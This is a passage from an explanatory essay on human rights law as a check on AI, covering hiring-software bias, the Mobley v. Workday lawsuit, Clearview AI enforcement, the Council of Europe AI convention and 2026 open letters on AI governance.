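5. The operator has a general duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable, so completing the paperwork is not enough.

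The law could also require a licence in advance for especially sensitive systems, such as government facial recognition in public places.

Finally, *traceability, evidence and proof* require the company to document its main design decisions and test results. The software must also log its operation so that outside experts can establish what happened when something goes wrong.

This framework's greatest strength is that the developer has to prove its case. A rejected applicant cannot inspect the software, and GNI's assessors depend partly on what a company agrees to show them. Under this framework, a company that withheld the evidence would fail. The AI Act has some of the same elements, including testing, record-keeping and fines, but a developer of recruitment software will assess its own product and need not persuade an authority before selling it.

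Yeung and colleagues admit that many of the necessary methods did not exist when they wrote. Engineers could not formally verify machine learning systems, that is, prove mathematically that the software does what its specification requires and nothing else. Some rights are also easier to build into software than others. They expected privacy and non-discrimination to be among the more manageable, but freedom of expression to be "fiendishly difficult". Critics of the safety case argue that a company that has to show its product is safe may look for reassuring evidence instead of dangers it has overlooked, and that a regulator with too few experts may not notice.

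The four principles offer less to an injured individual than to the public. An applicant's complaint could lead to a review of the software, and the authority could punish the company, but the applicant would have to seek compensation under other laws.

### What a rejected applicant can obtain

Suppose a 55-year-old bookkeeper applies for a job and is rejected within minutes. She does not know that the employer's software gives lower scores to people with long careers.

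If the vendor has only signed a set of ethical principles, she can quote them and ask for an investigation. A conscientious vendor might test its software and correct the fault, but it does not have to answer her.

The vendor's membership of a multi-stakeholder body would help the job applicant only if the body handled her kind of complaint. The Partnership on AI has no complaint procedure, and the Global Network Initiative's principles do not cover discrimination. A body modelled on the Fair Labor Association, which has obtained remedies for some factory workers, might persuade the vendor to correct the software. It would have less influence over the employer, which could reconsider her application but might not be a member. The vendor could also leave the body.

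Discrimination law gives her a claim that does not depend on anyone's membership in a voluntary body. In the United States, she would normally have to complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) before suing. If she won, a court could award her lost wages or order the employer to hire her. In some circumstances she would not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate, only that the software disadvantaged older people without justification.

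Her main difficulty would be evidence, because a single rejection reveals no pattern and even an honest audit can miss one. US regulators have traditionally treated it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. Imagine that 100 women and 100 men apply for each of two jobs:

| Job | Women selected | Men selected | Women's rate as a share of men's |
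|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 40 | 60 | 67% |
| Receptionist | 60 | 40 | 150% |
| Both together | 100 | 100 | 100% |

An audit that checks only overall results could find no difference between men and women even if women did much worse when they applied to be accountants. Stanford research described in HCAMag's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026) found this kind of hidden disparity in practice. Across 4 million applications for 1,700 positions, 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants were affected in ways that a standard audit would not have flagged. A vendor could therefore truthfully announce that its software had passed a voluntary audit even though the software still disadvantaged people applying for particular jobs.

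EU data protection law could help the bookkeeper obtain evidence. She can ask the employer for a copy of her personal data, which should include any score it holds about her, and the employer must normally respond within a month. If the software made the decision without meaningful human involvement, she can usually demand that a person review it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a software ranking that a recruiter follows.

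She can also claim compensation for damage caused by unlawful use of her data. But her own score would not show how the software treated other people, so she might still need a court to order disclosure. The United States has no general federal law of this kind, although California gives applicants some rights to see the data that larger businesses hold about them.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's lawsuit shows what these rights can achieve and how long enforcing them can take. *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) traces the dispute to a complaint he made in 2021.

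| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | Mobley complained to the EEOC |
| November 2022 | The EEOC dismissed his complaint |
| February 2023 | He sued Workday |
| January 2024 | The court dismissed the suit but let him amend it |
| July 2024 | The court allowed an amended version to proceed |
| May 2025 | The court provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim |
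| June 2026 | The court refused to dismiss claims under California law and a disability claim |
| November 2026 | Workday asked the court to break up the age group and reject wider class actions |
| March 2027 | The court is due to hear both requests |

Mobley first had to show that the law covered Workday, since the company sells software and did not employ him. According to Law and the Workplace (2024), the judge initially found too little to suggest that Workday was an employment agency. Mobley then argued that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and the judge allowed this claim to continue. If this argument had also failed, applicants would have had to pursue each employer separately.

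In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California said the applicants must show that Workday's software significantly disadvantages people over 40, identify the practice responsible and prove that it causes the disadvantage. Workday had objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. The judge replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to leave applicants uninformed. But she required only substantial allegations at that stage and left closer review of the evidence until later.

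Bot Mutiny reports that Workday challenged that evidence in its November filings. The company argues that the data disclosed in the case does not include applicants' ages, and that the applicants' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. It also says applicants reported the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. If the judge agrees and breaks up the group, each applicant would have to sue alone, which few could afford. The hearing on 9 March 2027 will decide whether they can sue together, not whether Workday discriminated.

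In the June 2026 ruling, the judge held that California law could protect applicants in other states because Workday had allegedly directed its conduct from its California headquarters. She also let the applicants pursue a claim that the software treats details such as employment gaps as signs of disability. Workday told HCAMag that its technology considers only qualifications and that it tests its products rigorously.

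The case has already produced information that applicants could not have demanded from a voluntary body. During disclosure, Workday explained that one feature compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer on a scale from "strong" to "low". The court said that an applicant with a low score could count as having been denied a recommendation.

But more than five years have passed since Mobley's first complaint. His own side caused some of the delay. In January 2026, a week before a deadline, his lawyers asked for six more months, and the judge questioned whether they could adequately represent the group without changing their approach or bringing in other lawyers.

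### Where binding law falls short

Laws can be hard to enforce across borders, as in the case of Clearview AI, a US company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. According to Su, Canadian privacy authorities found in 2021 that the company had subjected Canadians to mass surveillance. Clearview denied that Canadian law applied to it, but the authorities disagreed because the company had collected images of Canadians and marketed its services to Canadian police.

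European regulators also struggled to enforce their decisions against Clearview. In 2022 the French, Italian and Greek data protection authorities each fined the company €20 million. The French authority added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not shown that it had complied. In 2024 the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million and said it would investigate whether it could hold the directors personally liable. Clearview had no office in the EU, so the authorities had little to seize there.

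Regulators can still act against a company's local customers, as Sweden's authority did in 2021 when it fined the national police for using Clearview. A voluntary body would have had even less power over Clearview, which could have declined to join.

A law's effect also depends on the government that enforces it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), the EEOC supported Mobley when Workday tried to end the case, and cited guidance that it later deleted. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unintended discriminatory effects. Mobley could continue because US law lets individuals sue, but someone without a lawyer may have to rely on a federal agency.

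Another objection is that human rights law can be vague, although Su argues that it is much less vague than company ethics. Fairness alone has at least 21 definitions in computer science, whereas courts and campaigners have spent decades working out what non-discrimination means. Somebody must still translate court decisions into rules for a particular technology. A British court found that the police had violated human rights by using facial recognition, but its ruling did not stop all police use of the technology.

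Individual rights may also fail to address harm to groups. A man can object to a camera scanning his face, but his claim does not challenge the wider practice of collecting facial images and personal data. Su cites research showing that lawsuits over social rights in poorer countries have tended to benefit people with middle or high incomes. Courts can partly address this problem by hearing claims together or ordering institutions to change, as the European Court of Human Rights has sometimes done.

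A legal duty to assess human rights can become a paperwork exercise. Su describes how an outside auditor, assessing a Canadian company's mine in Eritrea in 2015, called the risk of child labour "remote". Workers there separately alleged torture, and in 2020 Canada's Supreme Court ruled that they did not have to sue the company in Eritrea. A bad assessment can help a company defend itself against the people it has harmed. The framework proposed by Yeung and colleagues would guard against bad assessments by letting a regulator reject the developer's case, but only if the regulator examined the evidence properly.

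States have a duty to protect human rights, but they also violate them with AI. Arkansas introduced an algorithm that sharply reduced care for severely disabled people, and some went for hours without access to food, toilets or medicine. A court stopped the state from using it. But Su finds no clear legal remedy for Uyghurs in Xinjiang, China, where authorities use facial recognition for mass surveillance. Binding obligations protect people from their own government only if a court or another institution can enforce them against it.

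### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has tried to set binding international obligations for AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join. The first signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed in 2025.

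To be bound by the convention's duties, a state must ratify it, not just sign it. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

States that ratify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence must make sure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must provide for risk assessment, effective remedies and independent oversight. People significantly affected by an AI system should be able to get enough information to challenge a decision and to complain to an authority. States must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

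These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state must declare whether it will apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. If the bookkeeper had applied to a private firm, her protection would depend on her government's choice. A government that prefers self-regulation might argue that a code of conduct, combined with existing law, is an appropriate measure.

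The convention also excludes national defence and allows states to exempt activities that protect national security. Access Now says such exceptions "make a mockery" of claims to protect rights, and points out that Israel signed while using AI to select targets in Gaza. It also reports calls during the negotiations to leave private companies out by default. The broadest exceptions cover some of the uses of AI that put people in the greatest danger, though the convention's defenders can argue, perhaps correctly, that a stricter text would have attracted fewer signatures.

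As with many human rights treaties, individuals cannot sue under the convention alone and must rely on the national laws that put it into effect. States report to one another on how they have carried it out. People in Council of Europe member states can also take their government to the European Court of Human Rights for violating the older European Convention on Human Rights.

### A letter against relying on a single treaty

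In October 2026 a group of academics, campaigners and technologists published *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*, an open letter from a project run by GNI and the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi. The Association for Progressive Communications' *MAP-AI Open Letter* reports 80 endorsers and summarises the letter's recommendations.

The letter's signatories want governments to base both national rules and international cooperation on human rights law. They also want leading AI companies to commit to the UN Guiding Principles, the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies and GNI's own principles, or to apply them more thoroughly. The letter therefore combines binding law with voluntary commitments. In the signatories' view, legislators should also involve people from outside the industry, to prevent companies from capturing the process and governments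 from abusing it.

However, the letter's signatories prefer several linked initiatives to a comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator. The United Nations would use its scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance to build agreement on a basic set of issues and coordinate the work. The international AI summits, the next of which is in Geneva, would raise money and hold participants to their promises.

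There are good practical reasons for this approach. Governments that disagree about surveillance or military AI are unlikely to accept one strong treaty, and the Council of Europe's convention shows how many exceptions even a smaller group of countries may demand. When one of several separate initiatives stalls, the others can still make progress. But companies and governments may choose the weakest initiative, and a summit cannot compel anyone to keep a promise. Su sees human rights law as a way to limit this, because it sets a common minimum for different countries.

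Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compares the human rights letter with three others from the same year. He directs GNI, so he is not a neutral observer. One of the others, *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,386 signatures from employees of leading AI companies by November, compared with 84 for the human rights letter. The remaining two call for independent evaluation of AI systems. All four support independent oversight, but relatively few people signed more than one, which Pielemeier sees as a sign of poor coordination.

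The human rights letter welcomes the AI employees' concerns but insists that they should not displace attention to harms people already suffer, such as discrimination. This position is more promising than Access Now's dismissal of future risks, because the same powers can be used to address both present and future harms. An inspector who can demand a developer's test results could check them for dangerous hacking abilities and for bias against older job applicants.
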